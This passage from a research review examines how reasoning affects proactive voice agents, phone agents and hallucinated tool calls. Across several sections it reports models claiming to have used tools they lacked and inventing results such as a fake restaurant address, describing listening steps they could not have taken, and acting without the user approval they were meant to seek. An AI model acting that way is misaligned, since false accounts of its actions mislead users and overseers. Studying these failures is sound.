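| Step-Audio-R1 | On | 0.876 | 0.291 | 0.734 | 0.87 |
| Mimo-Audio | Off | 0.491 | 0.255 | 0.496 | 0.50 |
| Mimo-Audio | On | 0.740 | 0.283 | 0.596 | 0.64 |

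The decision-execution gap (1 − q) narrowed in every pair, from 0.23 to 0.07 for Qwen3-Omni, from 0.31 to 0.13 for Step-Audio-R1, and from 0.50 to 0.36 for Mimo-Audio. That supports the claim, but the narrower gap does not explain most of the rise in response accuracy.

### Better decisions and better responses

Response accuracy also rises when a model makes better trigger decisions. To separate the two effects, we can combine the decisions Qwen3-Omni made with thinking and the q it had without:

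0.5 × 0.742 × 0.77 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.169) = 0.701

Better decisions alone would therefore have raised its response accuracy from 0.573 to 0.701, a gain of about 0.13. Better execution accounts for the remaining 0.06, which brings the score to 0.759. The same calculation for all three models gives:

| Model | Total gain | From trigger decisions | From execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.186 | 0.128 | 0.058 |
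| Step-Audio-R1 | 0.341 | 0.265 | 0.076 |
| Mimo-Audio | 0.100 | 0.049 | 0.051 |

Changing execution first and decisions second gives almost the same split for the first two models but reduces execution's share for Mimo-Audio from half to a third.

Step-Audio-R1 gained so much mainly because it no longer interrupted constantly. Even with thinking, these models would be tiresome in daily use. If one moment in a hundred contained a trigger, Qwen3-Omni with thinking would step in wrongly about 167 times in 1,000 moments, down from 378 without thinking. It would step in correctly about 7 times in either case.

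### Comparing responses to the same triggers

Thinking also changes which triggers a model catches, so a higher q could mean that it answered easier cases. This problem doesn't affect Step-Audio-R1 on the task of following a conversation until a certain topic comes up, because it caught all 125 triggers with and without thinking. Its q rose from 0.81 to 0.87 with thinking. Mimo-Audio comes close to this on unstated intentions, catching about 179 of 211 without thinking and 177 with it, and its q rose from 0.55 to 0.67. These two results are the best signs in the benchmark that thinking improves the response itself.

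Qwen3-Omni's result on unstated intentions is harder to interpret. Its q rose from 0.77 to 0.86, but it caught only 58% of the triggers, down from 75%. q would have risen just as much if the model had merely missed cases on which it used to average about 0.49 and answered the rest no better than before. If a missed trigger counts as no help, the average help per trigger fell from 0.58 to 0.50. But false alarms on this task also fell, from 20% to 3%.

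The largest changes came in the contradiction task, where the models without thinking could barely tell contradictions from harmless remarks. With thinking, Qwen3-Omni interrupted in 74% of the cases with a contradiction and 6% of those without, and its q rose from 0.64 to 0.97. Step-Audio-R1 improved almost as much. Because q counts a failure to notice as bad execution, much of this rise probably comes from noticing more contradictions rather than from carrying out decisions better.

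The pairs are also not perfectly matched. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) lists the thinking version as a separate model, so the difference between the two versions may include effects of training. Step-Audio-R1 learned to reason before replying, so switching off its thinking puts it at a disadvantage.

### Reporting sounds that did not occur

Thinking had a different effect when the models had to listen for a sound that the user had named in advance, such as an alarm. All three raised more false alarms:

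| Model | Recall, off | Recall, on | False positive rate, off | False positive rate, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.600 | 0.920 | 0.400 | 0.680 |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 0.840 | 0.893 | 0.360 | 0.680 |
| Mimo-Audio | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.107 | 0.533 |

The task has only 75 silent cases, but the increases in false alarms are too large to dismiss. Qwen3-Omni went from 30 to 51, Step-Audio-R1 from 27 to 51, and Mimo-Audio from 8 to 40.

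Qwen3-Omni and Mimo-Audio also identified many more of the real sounds. They became more likely to report a sound, and slightly better at detecting whether one had occurred. Step-Audio-R1 became worse at this. The difference between its recall and its false positive rate fell from 0.48 to 0.21, and its response accuracy on the task fell from 0.693 to 0.587.

The trigger decision is at fault, because q rose on this task: all three models responded better than before when they were right to speak. Xu and colleagues credit chain-of-thought with improving the other three tasks but don't explain the result on this one.

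### Reasoning about words instead of sounds

StepFun's *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report*, which predates ProVoice-Bench, offers a possible explanation. It says that audio models often reason about a transcript or caption of a recording when they should reason about its sound. For example, a model might call a song sad because the lyrics mention sadness, and ignore the minor key and falling melody. The report calls this "textual surrogate reasoning" and attributes it to training, because most audio models learn to reason from examples written by text models.

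This could produce false alarms in the sound task. If the user has asked for a warning when the doorbell rings, the word "doorbell" is in the model's input whether or not the bell rings. A model that reasons mainly from words could conclude from that word alone that the bell rang. That would raise both recall and false positives, as happened here. This is a conjecture, because Xu and colleagues did not publish the models' reasoning.

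Step-Audio-R1 was trained to overcome this habit. Its developers chose questions that require close listening, had the model write several answers to each, and trained it on the answers that mentioned features of the sound, followed logically and were correct. They then repeated the process. Yet thinking hurt Step-Audio-R1 more than any other model in the sound task, so either the training didn't transfer to this kind of listening or the explanation is incomplete.

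One weakness of the remedy is that a model can mention a feature without having heard it. In a published example, Step-Audio-R1 analyses a song for a user. Its reasoning describes checking the key, settling on C sharp minor, and tapping its foot to estimate the tempo. The model can't have estimated the tempo this way because it has no body, and the report doesn't indicate whether the key was right.

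Other studies also find that reasoning helps less with listening than with working things out, though they disagree about whether it does harm:

- *Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (2026) found that a model with added reasoning followed spoken instructions better but recognised audio less well. When asked to transcribe speech, it tended to translate it into the language it reasoned in. It read emotion better when the words carried it and worse when the tone of voice did.
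- *Continuous Audio Thinking for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) added a thinking step to Audio Flamingo 3 without retraining it. Scores fell on a clear majority of the tests, most of all on describing recordings and answering open-ended questions.
- *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions* (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking versions of several models, including Mimo-Audio. Thinking raised accuracy by about 0.03 when a model could recognise the answer directly and by about 0.12 when the question came in two steps.

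Qwen's developers report the same division within one family. Their thinking model scored 62.9 on a test of mathematics in images, compared with 56.3 for the standard model, but it did slightly worse on counting objects and on all three video tests, and worse at transcribing speech and understanding music. On clean English recordings, the thinking model got 2.22% of words wrong, while the older Qwen2.5-Omni got 1.74% wrong. The developers suggest that reasoning may make hallucination more likely on such tasks, but they don't measure this.

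Better training may reduce the problem. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that models reason better about audio if they first extract more information from it. StepFun also changed its training for the next version. The *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) shows an increase from 64.4 to 82.8 on 87 questions about qualities of the speaker's voice, such as age or speed, but only from 77.0 to 77.9 on MMAU, a broader audio test. The report does not include a comparison with thinking switched off.

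### Learning to reason before calling a tool

In *ContextAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning in an agent that reasons over text rather than raw sound or images. Other models first convert video from the user's smart glasses, speech from the earphones and notifications from the phone into text. A language model then reads this text with a profile of the user, rates the need for help from 1 to 5, and plans tool calls if the rating is at least 3.

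The researchers trained the model on examples that included reasoning by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then trained another copy without the reasoning. These are the results in percent. The first test set contains written descriptions of situations, and the second also has matching recordings:

| Test set | Reasoning | Trigger accuracy | Choice of tools (F1) | Arguments correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions | No | 85.7 | 61.2 | 41.9 |
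| Written descriptions | Yes | 87.4 | 62.6 | 44.8 |
| Recordings | No | 82.0 | 62.5 | 40.9 |
| Recordings | Yes | 83.0 | 64.5 | 48.6 |

Here reasoning helped most with the arguments, the last part of the tool call. Yang and colleagues score arguments only where the model chose the right tools, so this measure nearly isolates one part of execution. The trigger decision hardly improved. On the recordings, the published rates are consistent with about 100 test cases, so the one-point gain would be a single case.

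The copy trained on Claude's reasoning also had more to learn from, since each example explained why a particular tool was appropriate. Some of its advantage may come from those explanations rather than from writing out its own reasoning when it acts.

Showing a model a few examples of reasoning in its instructions, without any training, had less consistent effects. In six comparisons across three small models, it improved tool choice four times but lowered argument accuracy four times. Adding reasoning to the examples lowered Llama 3.1 8B's argument accuracy from 26.9% to 20.9%.

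### Phone tasks that reasoning broke

Zhang, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?*, looked beyond average scores. They ran phone agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and counted two groups of tasks. An agent had "broken" a task if it succeeded without reasoning but failed with it, and "rescued" a task if the reverse happened. The table shows one setup from each test, in percent of all tasks:

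| Test | Gemini, broken | Gemini, rescued | Claude, broken | Claude, rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving an item's position on the screen | 36.1 | 7.4 | 17.9 | 1.8 |
| Choosing the next action from a fixed screenshot | 8.4 | 10.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Completing a task on a working phone | 12.2 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 10.4 |

Reasoning hurt performance most when the model had to give an item's exact position as a box around it. When the model had to give the item's centre instead, reasoning lowered Gemini's score from 53.0% to 23.3% but raised Claude's from 6.4% to 15.0%. Position errors almost disappeared in the second test, where the agents received a list of the items on the screen and their coordinates.

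On the working phone, reasoning raised Claude's completion rate from 55.2% to 64.7%, a record at the time. Some task outcomes would have changed by chance.

The researchers examined 67 actions on the fixed screenshots that Claude got right without reasoning but wrong with it. In six of them (8.9%), the reasoning was correct but the response didn't match it. The researchers blamed about three-quarters of the failures on the test, mainly because it accepted only one action when several would have worked. The study therefore provides little evidence that agents often reason correctly and then do something else.

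### Newer phone agents

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, repeated the comparison on newer open models. They compared six pairs, with and without thinking, in six test settings. Thinking lowered the share of exactly correct actions in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The three exceptions were all on CAGUI, the collection of tasks in Chinese apps. The largest drop was from 70.3% to 56.6%, for a version of Xiaomi's MiMo-VL.

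In a test of how much of this was chance, three models attempted each of 3,438 steps 512 times. Thinking helped on steps that a model often got wrong and hurt on steps that it reliably got right. Part of that pattern is unavoidable, because a model that always gets a step right can only get worse. The overall drop in accuracy is more informative. Thinking made the models try a wider range of actions, which did more harm than good on a single attempt.

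The thinking models did better when each model had eight attempts at a step and any right answer counted as solving it. An agent that can see its mistake and go back has something like those extra attempts, which may be why thinking helped Claude on a working phone. An assistant that speaks in someone's ear doesn't get them, because it can't take back what it has said.

Qu and colleagues also checked whether the actions of one agent, GUI-Owl-7B, matched its reasoning. The action was correct in 73.7% of the steps where they matched and 18.3% of those where they didn't. About half of the wrong actions didn't match the reasoning, a much larger share than Zhang and colleagues' six cases in 67. However, a mismatch doesn't mean the reasoning was right, since the reasoning and the action can both be wrong in different ways. The combined judgments of the three models that checked for matches agreed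 with human labels about 90% of the time.

### Combining facts and finding positions

Thinking should help most when a model has to combine facts from different sources, such as what someone just said and an entry in their calendar, because the model can write those facts down together before it acts.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this in text only, with agents that had to work out from a long history which files were locked and avoid moving them. Qwen3-8B's own reasoning cut the share of its attempted file moves that broke the rule from 49% to 6%, and Qwen3.5-9B's cut it from 40% to 4%. Measured across all prompts, the reduction was smaller, at about five violations per 100, because the models tried to move a file on only some of them.

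Extra text alone didn't explain the improvement, since equally fluent reasoning written for a different history didn't give the same benefit. Giving the models a correct table of the locked files reduced the rates only to 32% and 16%, and they often moved a file that the table listed as locked. Working out the answer evidently helped these models more than reading it.

Reasoning can't supply missing facts. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested whether a text-only personal agent, running on DeepSeek-Flash, took account of what it and the user had already established. When the agent had only the raw conversation history, reasoning raised its score from 0.06 to 0.16. When the researchers stated the status of each piece of information, the agent scored 0.43 without reasoning and 0.73 with it. With two existing memory systems, reasoning made the agent worse.

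Finding an exact position on a screen often doesn't require combining information. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) found that reasoning could mislead a model that had been told directly which item to find, but helped when the instruction described the item by its position relative to another. *GUI-Libra* (2026) found that models located items less accurately the longer their responses were. It also trained copies of one small model with and without long reasoning, and the copy with long reasoning did substantially worse, which suggests that the correlation isn't only due to harder items prompting longer reasoning.

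Robots show a similar split. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that thinking improved both perception and planning for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, but reduced success at alignment and navigation, which require precise movements. So thinking seems to harm perception when a model has to report exactly what it heard or where something is, and less when it has to interpret a scene.

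More reasoning can also fail to improve an agent's judgement. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in ten simulated scenarios, each lasting a week or more, in which it worked with text and tools. Moving from no reasoning to the highest setting raised its score for finding and doing useful work from 50.0 to 58.9 out of 100, but its trust scores levelled off. One of these scores measures whether the agent goes only as far as the user wants, for instance by asking before it adds an event to the calendar. In a companion study with 30 people, trust dropped sharply after an agent acted without the approval it was supposed to seek, even though the outcome was correct.

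Finally, thinking can lead a model to skip a tool it needs. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes text-only cases in which thinking led an agent to do a calculation without a tool and get it wrong, to search for confirmation of something it already believed, or to decide that a document was inaccessible without trying to open it.

### The cost of delay

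ProVoice-Bench doesn't penalise slow answers, so the time a model spends thinking doesn't lower its score. In live use, thinking delays the response. Late in its training, Step-Audio-R1 wrote roughly 2,300 to 2,800 tokens of reasoning per question. At 100 tokens per second, 2,500 tokens would take 25 seconds, whereas Qwen3-Omni can begin a spoken reply in about a quarter of a second. In Zhang and colleagues' phone tests, Claude produced 3 to 15 times as much output with reasoning as without it.

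Urgent warnings, such as the one about the open manhole, can't wait for long reasoning. In *Omni-Life*, an extra ten seconds recovered few of the missed interventions, but a model that thought for ten seconds before replying would use up all of that time.

Models can reduce the delay that thinking adds by starting to think before they need to respond. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) had text-only models prepare while the user was still typing, which cut the delay substantially and kept most of the benefit of thinking. The delay fell less when the user's reply was harder to predict. In an example from *Video Streaming Thinking* (2026), a model that reasoned after hearing a question about a video took 9.53 seconds to answer, while another that had reasoned as it watched took 0.51 seconds. StepFun adapted Step-Audio-R1 to think while it listens and speaks, and this version started replying after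 0.92 seconds.

Thinking early can also lead models to act too early. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) found that 12 of 13 families of text-only models made some tool calls too soon when they thought continuously, at rates of 2% to 32%. None did so when they waited for their turn. *Heartbeat Thinking* (2026) reports that one voice system made its correct tool calls an average of 2.74 seconds before the user finished speaking. Calling early is useful for a search but risky for a booking, which the user may be about to correct.

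A proactive assistant also has to decide when to start thinking, because it isn't responding to a question. If it wrote 2,500 tokens every five seconds to decide whether to speak, it would write 1.8 million tokens an hour, nearly all of them to conclude that it should stay silent.

A developer could avoid this by using a quick model for the trigger decision and a slower one that thinks before responding. But most of the gain on ProVoice-Bench came from better trigger decisions. If Qwen3-Omni had kept the decisions it made without thinking and improved only its responses, its response accuracy would have risen from 0.573 to about 0.63, well short of the 0.759 it reached with thinking. The slower model could recover some of the difference by cancelling false alarms, as the larger model in *LLAMAPIE* can, but it would not run when the quick model missed a trigger.

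## Why training for reasoning can increase hallucinated tool calls

In ProVoice-Bench, the agent always has a suitable tool when it should intervene. Thinking improved most of the results there, but the benchmark doesn't test what a thinking model does when it should respond and none of its tools can help. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, October 2025) tested that situation in a text-only study of mainly small open models. It found that models trained to reason hallucinated tool calls more often than comparable models without that training, sometimes far more often.

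### A test with no suitable tool

The researchers built a benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, around 296 tools from areas such as transport, finance and healthcare. ChatGPT-4o wrote two requests for each tool, and annotators removed any that a model could answer from general knowledge. The requests belong to two conditions:

- No tool: the user asks the model to use a named tool, such as one that looks up restaurant addresses, but the model has no tools at all.
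- Distractor: the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has one tool that can't do it.

The right response is always to decline. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that a judge model, DeepSeek-R1, marks as hallucinated, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

When asked for a restaurant's address, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". In a distractor case, a version of the same model was asked to change a project's end date, but its only tool changed vehicle routes. It called that tool with the project's code as the route name.

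In the no-tool condition, the user's request implies that the tool exists, so the score partly measures whether a model will contradict the user. The distractor condition is closer to everyday use, where someone might ask an assistant to move a dentist appointment without knowing which tools it has.

### From tool training to mathematics

In the first experiment, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is trained to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The tasks came from SynTool, an artificial dataset that requires several tool calls per question. The model reasoned in writing before each call. Its hallucination rates in both conditions rose as its task score rose.

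To test whether the model had simply picked up a habit of calling tools, the researchers trained it separately on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. Its hallucination rates rose again.

They then compared existing models. Some had learned to reason through distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. Others had a thinking mode or a separate thinking version. These are the hallucination rates in percent:

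| Model | No tool, standard | No tool, reasoning | Distractor, standard | Distractor, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (distilled) | 34.8 | 74.3 | 54.7 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (distilled) | 62.5 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B (switchable) | 4.1 | 5.4 | 36.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B (switchable) | 5.1 | 8.8 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B (separate version) | 3.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (separate version) | 3.7 | 6.1 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
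| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 10.8 | 17.6 | 33.8 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 (separate version) | 1.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 21.3 |

All eight pairs got worse in both conditions, so the direction is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the effect varies widely. Only the Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B pairs compare the same model with thinking on and off. For Qwen3-32B without tools, the rise from 5.1% to 8.8% is about 11 more requests out of 296. In the other six pairs, the two models also differ in their training, which may explain some of the larger increases.

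### Training with and without a reasoning step

To separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning, the researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SynTool with the same tasks, reward and training settings. One version had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly.

| Version | Hallucination, no tool (%) | Hallucination, distractor (%) | Task reward |
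|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

After training with reasoning, the model's score on a test of following instructions fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5. The increase in hallucination was therefore not part of a general decline. Yin and colleagues conclude that it is most closely associated with the reasoning step rather than with reinforcement learning in general.

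However, the model that reasoned also learned the task much better, gaining 0.23 in reward compared with 0.06. Any model that improved that much on these tasks might hallucinate more, with or without reasoning. For each 0.01 of reward gained, the hallucination rate on no-tool requests rose by 1.1 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it. Reasoning still looks worse on this rough measure, but hallucination may not rise in proportion to reward. A fairer comparison would use a checkpoint of the reasoning model from when its reward was also 0.28. If that checkpoint hallucinated on about 41% of the no-tool requests, better learning would explain the difference. If it hallucinated much more, the reasoning step would be the more likely cause.

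### What the model gains by declining

Both versions had the same reward, so the reward alone can't explain the difference between them. It could still explain why hallucination rose at all. The tool training and the mathematics training both used a method called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which in the method's simplest form is:

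advantage = reward for the attempt − average reward for the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and gets two right. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives the two right attempts an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. An attempt that ends with "I don't know" gets −0.25, the same as a wrong answer. The SynTool tasks always came with the tools needed to solve them, so declining could never get a reward there either.

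Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that this explains why mathematics training affects tool calls. The model learns to always produce an answer, so it also produces one when it should decline. This is a position paper with no experiment, but the argument fits what happened in both kinds of training.

Reasoning could increase hallucinated tool calls by letting the model justify a bad call. In one example, a user wanted to switch to a different highway, and the only available tool updated a vehicle's sensor calibration. The model trained with reasoning called the tool, writing that a newer calibration might help it choose the best route. But the original model made the same call with a similar justification, so this can also happen without training in reasoning.

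### Keeping the reasoning and changing the reward

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, came closer to testing the reward explanation, using text-only mathematics. One of their four models was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model at the centre of *The Reasoning Trap*. They trained one copy on solvable competition problems. For another, they replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a necessary number, and rewarded the model for replying "I don't know" to those. Both copies reasoned before answering. These are their results in percent:

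| Test | Solvable problems only | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Refused unanswerable mathematics problems | 8 | 85 |
| Refused unanswerable factual questions | 9 | 99 |
| Correct on GSM8K | 90 | 85 |
| Correct on MATH-500 | 72 | 72 |
| Correct on AMC 2023 | 57 | 50 |

A model can therefore reason at length and still decline, if training has rewarded it for declining. Accuracy fell only slightly on most of the tests. The remedy barely worked on the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), which still refused only 4% of the mathematics problems from the first test.

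The experiment doesn't settle the question for tool calls. It changed the training problems along with the reward, and every training problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when unsure. All the answerable tests were in mathematics, so a model that had started refusing factual questions indiscriminately would still have scored 99% on the unanswerable ones.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 312 papers and reports on hallucination in text-based reasoning. None of the 58 sources checked in detail showed that a single change, with everything else held equal, had improved a model's reasoning while making it less factually reliable. One comparison of twelve systems found that factual accuracy rose after some training recipes and fell after others, but the recipes differed in several ways.

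Yu and colleagues consider it well supported that rewards can favour answering over declining, but they say one experiment is missing. Researchers would train copies of one model with different, randomly assigned rewards, keeping the data, training budget and tests the same, and repeat the training several times to rule out luck. A version for tool use would also test each reward with and without a reasoning step during training. That would show whether the jump to 90.2% requires reasoning, a reward that never gives credit for declining, or both.

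### Changes inside the model

Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause in the model's activations. They compared the model before and after mathematics training using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = HSIC(K, L) ÷ √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

K is a table of how similar the original model's representations are for each pair of inputs, L is the same table for the trained model, and HSIC measures how closely the two tables match. A CKA of 1 means the two models represent the relations between inputs in the same way, and 0 means their representations have nothing in common.

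CKA stayed above 0.9 in every layer for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for requests from SimpleToolHalluBench. The researchers describe this drop as a collapse of the model's representations of tools.

These changes occurred alongside the rise in hallucination, but nobody has shown that they caused it, and another result from the same study makes a causal link less likely. The model trained on SynTool with reasoning hallucinated on 90.2% of the no-tool requests, yet its early layers changed less, and by about as much for mathematics problems as for tool tasks, with CKA falling to between 0.86 and 0.88. The two analyses used different tool requests, which could explain part of the difference in size.

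The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell correct responses from hallucinated ones by their activations. In the later layers, it was right more than 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two kinds of response differ most in these layers, but the difference could be a result of the choice to hallucinate rather than its cause.

Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, tested whether the neurons (individual computing units) that predict unnecessary tool calls also control them, using text-only tasks and six small open models. Between 2 and 16 of a model's neurons were enough to predict these calls very accurately. However, a random selection of neurons predicted them almost as well, and altering the most predictive neurons had no more effect than altering others. Adjusting broader patterns of activity did make the models call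 tools more or less often. A signal that predicts a bad call may therefore not help a developer prevent it.

### Two remedies and a trade-off

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the model trained with reasoning. One was an instruction not to use any tool the model hadn't been given. The other was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better. In the better response, the model used the right tool if it was available and otherwise stated that it was missing.

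| Version | Hallucination, no tool (%) | Hallucination, distractor (%) | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| With the instruction | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| With preference training | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

The instruction barely helped. Preference training prevented many of the hallucinations but removed almost half of the reward gained from the earlier training. The model still hallucinated more than it had before any training, when its no-tool rate was 34.8%.

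Two remedies tested on one model are too little evidence for the researchers' conclusion that reducing hallucination "unavoidably" makes a model less useful. Both remedies were also applied after reinforcement learning, when the model had already learned to act every time. Ke and colleagues found no such trade-off. They adjusted a model's internal activity only when a detector predicted an error, steering it towards declining in some cases and calling a tool in others. On average across their six models, unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, while correct calls rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. However, none of those models had gone through the training that produced the 90.2% rate.

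### Paying the model to decline

Developers can also reward the model for not calling a tool during reinforcement learning. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), some training tasks have no suitable tool call, and the model gets the full reward of 1 for making no call and 0 for making any. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a penalty for each call that a judge model labels unnecessary. *ASTRA* (2026) adds irrelevant tools to the training tasks so that the model learns to ignore them. This works better when the added tools range from close matches for the right tool to unrelated ones.

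*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the most relevant results because it trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that already reasons. Part of the reward was for correctly deciding whether to call a tool. On When2Call, the text-only test in which a model can also ask a question or decline, accuracy rose from about 69% to 81%. Without that part of the reward, accuracy reached only 72%, and the model was worse at recognising when not to call a tool. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a reasoning model's decisions about whether to call a tool if the reward covers them.

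Too much training on declining to call tools can make a model fail to use the tools it has. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a small model trained on examples, about 16% of which began without a tool call. In 255 of the 374 cases where the model then failed to use its tools, it told the user that it lacked access to a tool it had just been given. When the researchers filtered out the examples responsible, the model used its tools again, but the filter had also removed good examples of declining. On 240 requests with only irrelevant tools available, the model made calls in 33 more cases than it had before any training.

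Changing how a model writes its calls can have a similar effect without any training. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) compared models that wrote freely with models that had to follow a fixed output format. With the fixed format, models chose the right tool more often in all six comparisons, but correctly declined to call a tool less often in five. The models seem to have become more willing to call tools in general, without getting better at judging when they should.

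### Larger and newer models

Thinking can also make models less likely to call tools. Ke and colleagues used the same two conditions as *The Reasoning Trap* and found that thinking made Qwen3 models less likely to call an unsuitable tool, but more likely to miss a call they needed. They counted only actual calls, whereas *The Reasoning Trap* also counted direct answers and false claims about tools. A thinking model could make fewer calls and more false claims, which would raise one score and lower the other. The two studies also used different prompts.

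*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on leading commercial models. It tests 17 models on 263 pairs of text-only tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, such as a missing tool, so that the agent should complete one and decline the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

Missing or insufficient tools were the easiest of eight reasons to decline. On average, the models got both versions right in 67% of these pairs, compared with 28% when they had to notice conflicting evidence. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the matching task, they always declined the version with insufficient tools. There were fewer than 40 such pairs, but these models still did much better than one that hallucinates on nine requests in ten.

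Across all eight reasons, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have done and correctly declined only 59% of the others. Whether a model could do a task barely predicted whether it would decline the flawed version. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved by declining more often, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at declining. The Claude and Gemini results suggest that better task performance doesn't always make agents less willing to decline.

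More recent models can still fail badly when a tool is available but can't provide an answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents on unanswerable questions with a search tool that could report finding nothing relevant. Search-R1, whose training never rewarded "unknown", declined to answer less than 1% of the time, which fits the reward explanation. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3.2% of the time on average, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models averaged 83.7%. The two stronger Claude models declined 17.3% of the time when the prompt told them to decline if necessary. The study doesn't establish why they ignored the tool's report.

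In multimodal tests, the effect of thinking depends on the model and the task. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested models on answerable and unanswerable questions about videos. Thinking raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash declined unanswerable questions by 4 to 13 percentage points, but a larger reasoning budget hardly changed how well Gemini 3.1 Pro judged when to answer. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) gave extra tools to agents that operate a computer from screenshots. The tools helped the thinking model complete more tasks but made the model without thinking do worse. The model without thinking was also the one that invented tool names.

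### How often a suitable tool exists

Whether the model trained with reasoning is an improvement depends on how often users ask for something its tools can do. Let s be the share of requests with a suitable tool. If we treat the task reward as a success rate, and count every failure equally, then:

overall success = s × reward + (1 − s) × (1 − hallucination rate)

Using the no-tool hallucination rates from *The Reasoning Trap*, this gives:

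| Requests with a suitable tool | Before training | Trained with reasoning | With preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

The model trained with reasoning does better than the original only when more than about 71% of requests have a suitable tool. Every request in SynTool has one and no request in SimpleToolHalluBench does, so the same model can do very well on the first benchmark and very badly on the second. In practice the threshold should be higher, because an invented booking usually does more harm than an unnecessary refusal.

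ProVoice-Bench lies between the two, but the restraint it rewards is staying silent when the user doesn't need help. An agent can be good at that and still invent a call when the user needs something that none of its tools can do. Researchers could test this by removing the necessary tool from some of the cases with a trigger, then running each model with and without thinking. The right response would then be to speak up about the dentist appointment and say that the assistant can't move it.
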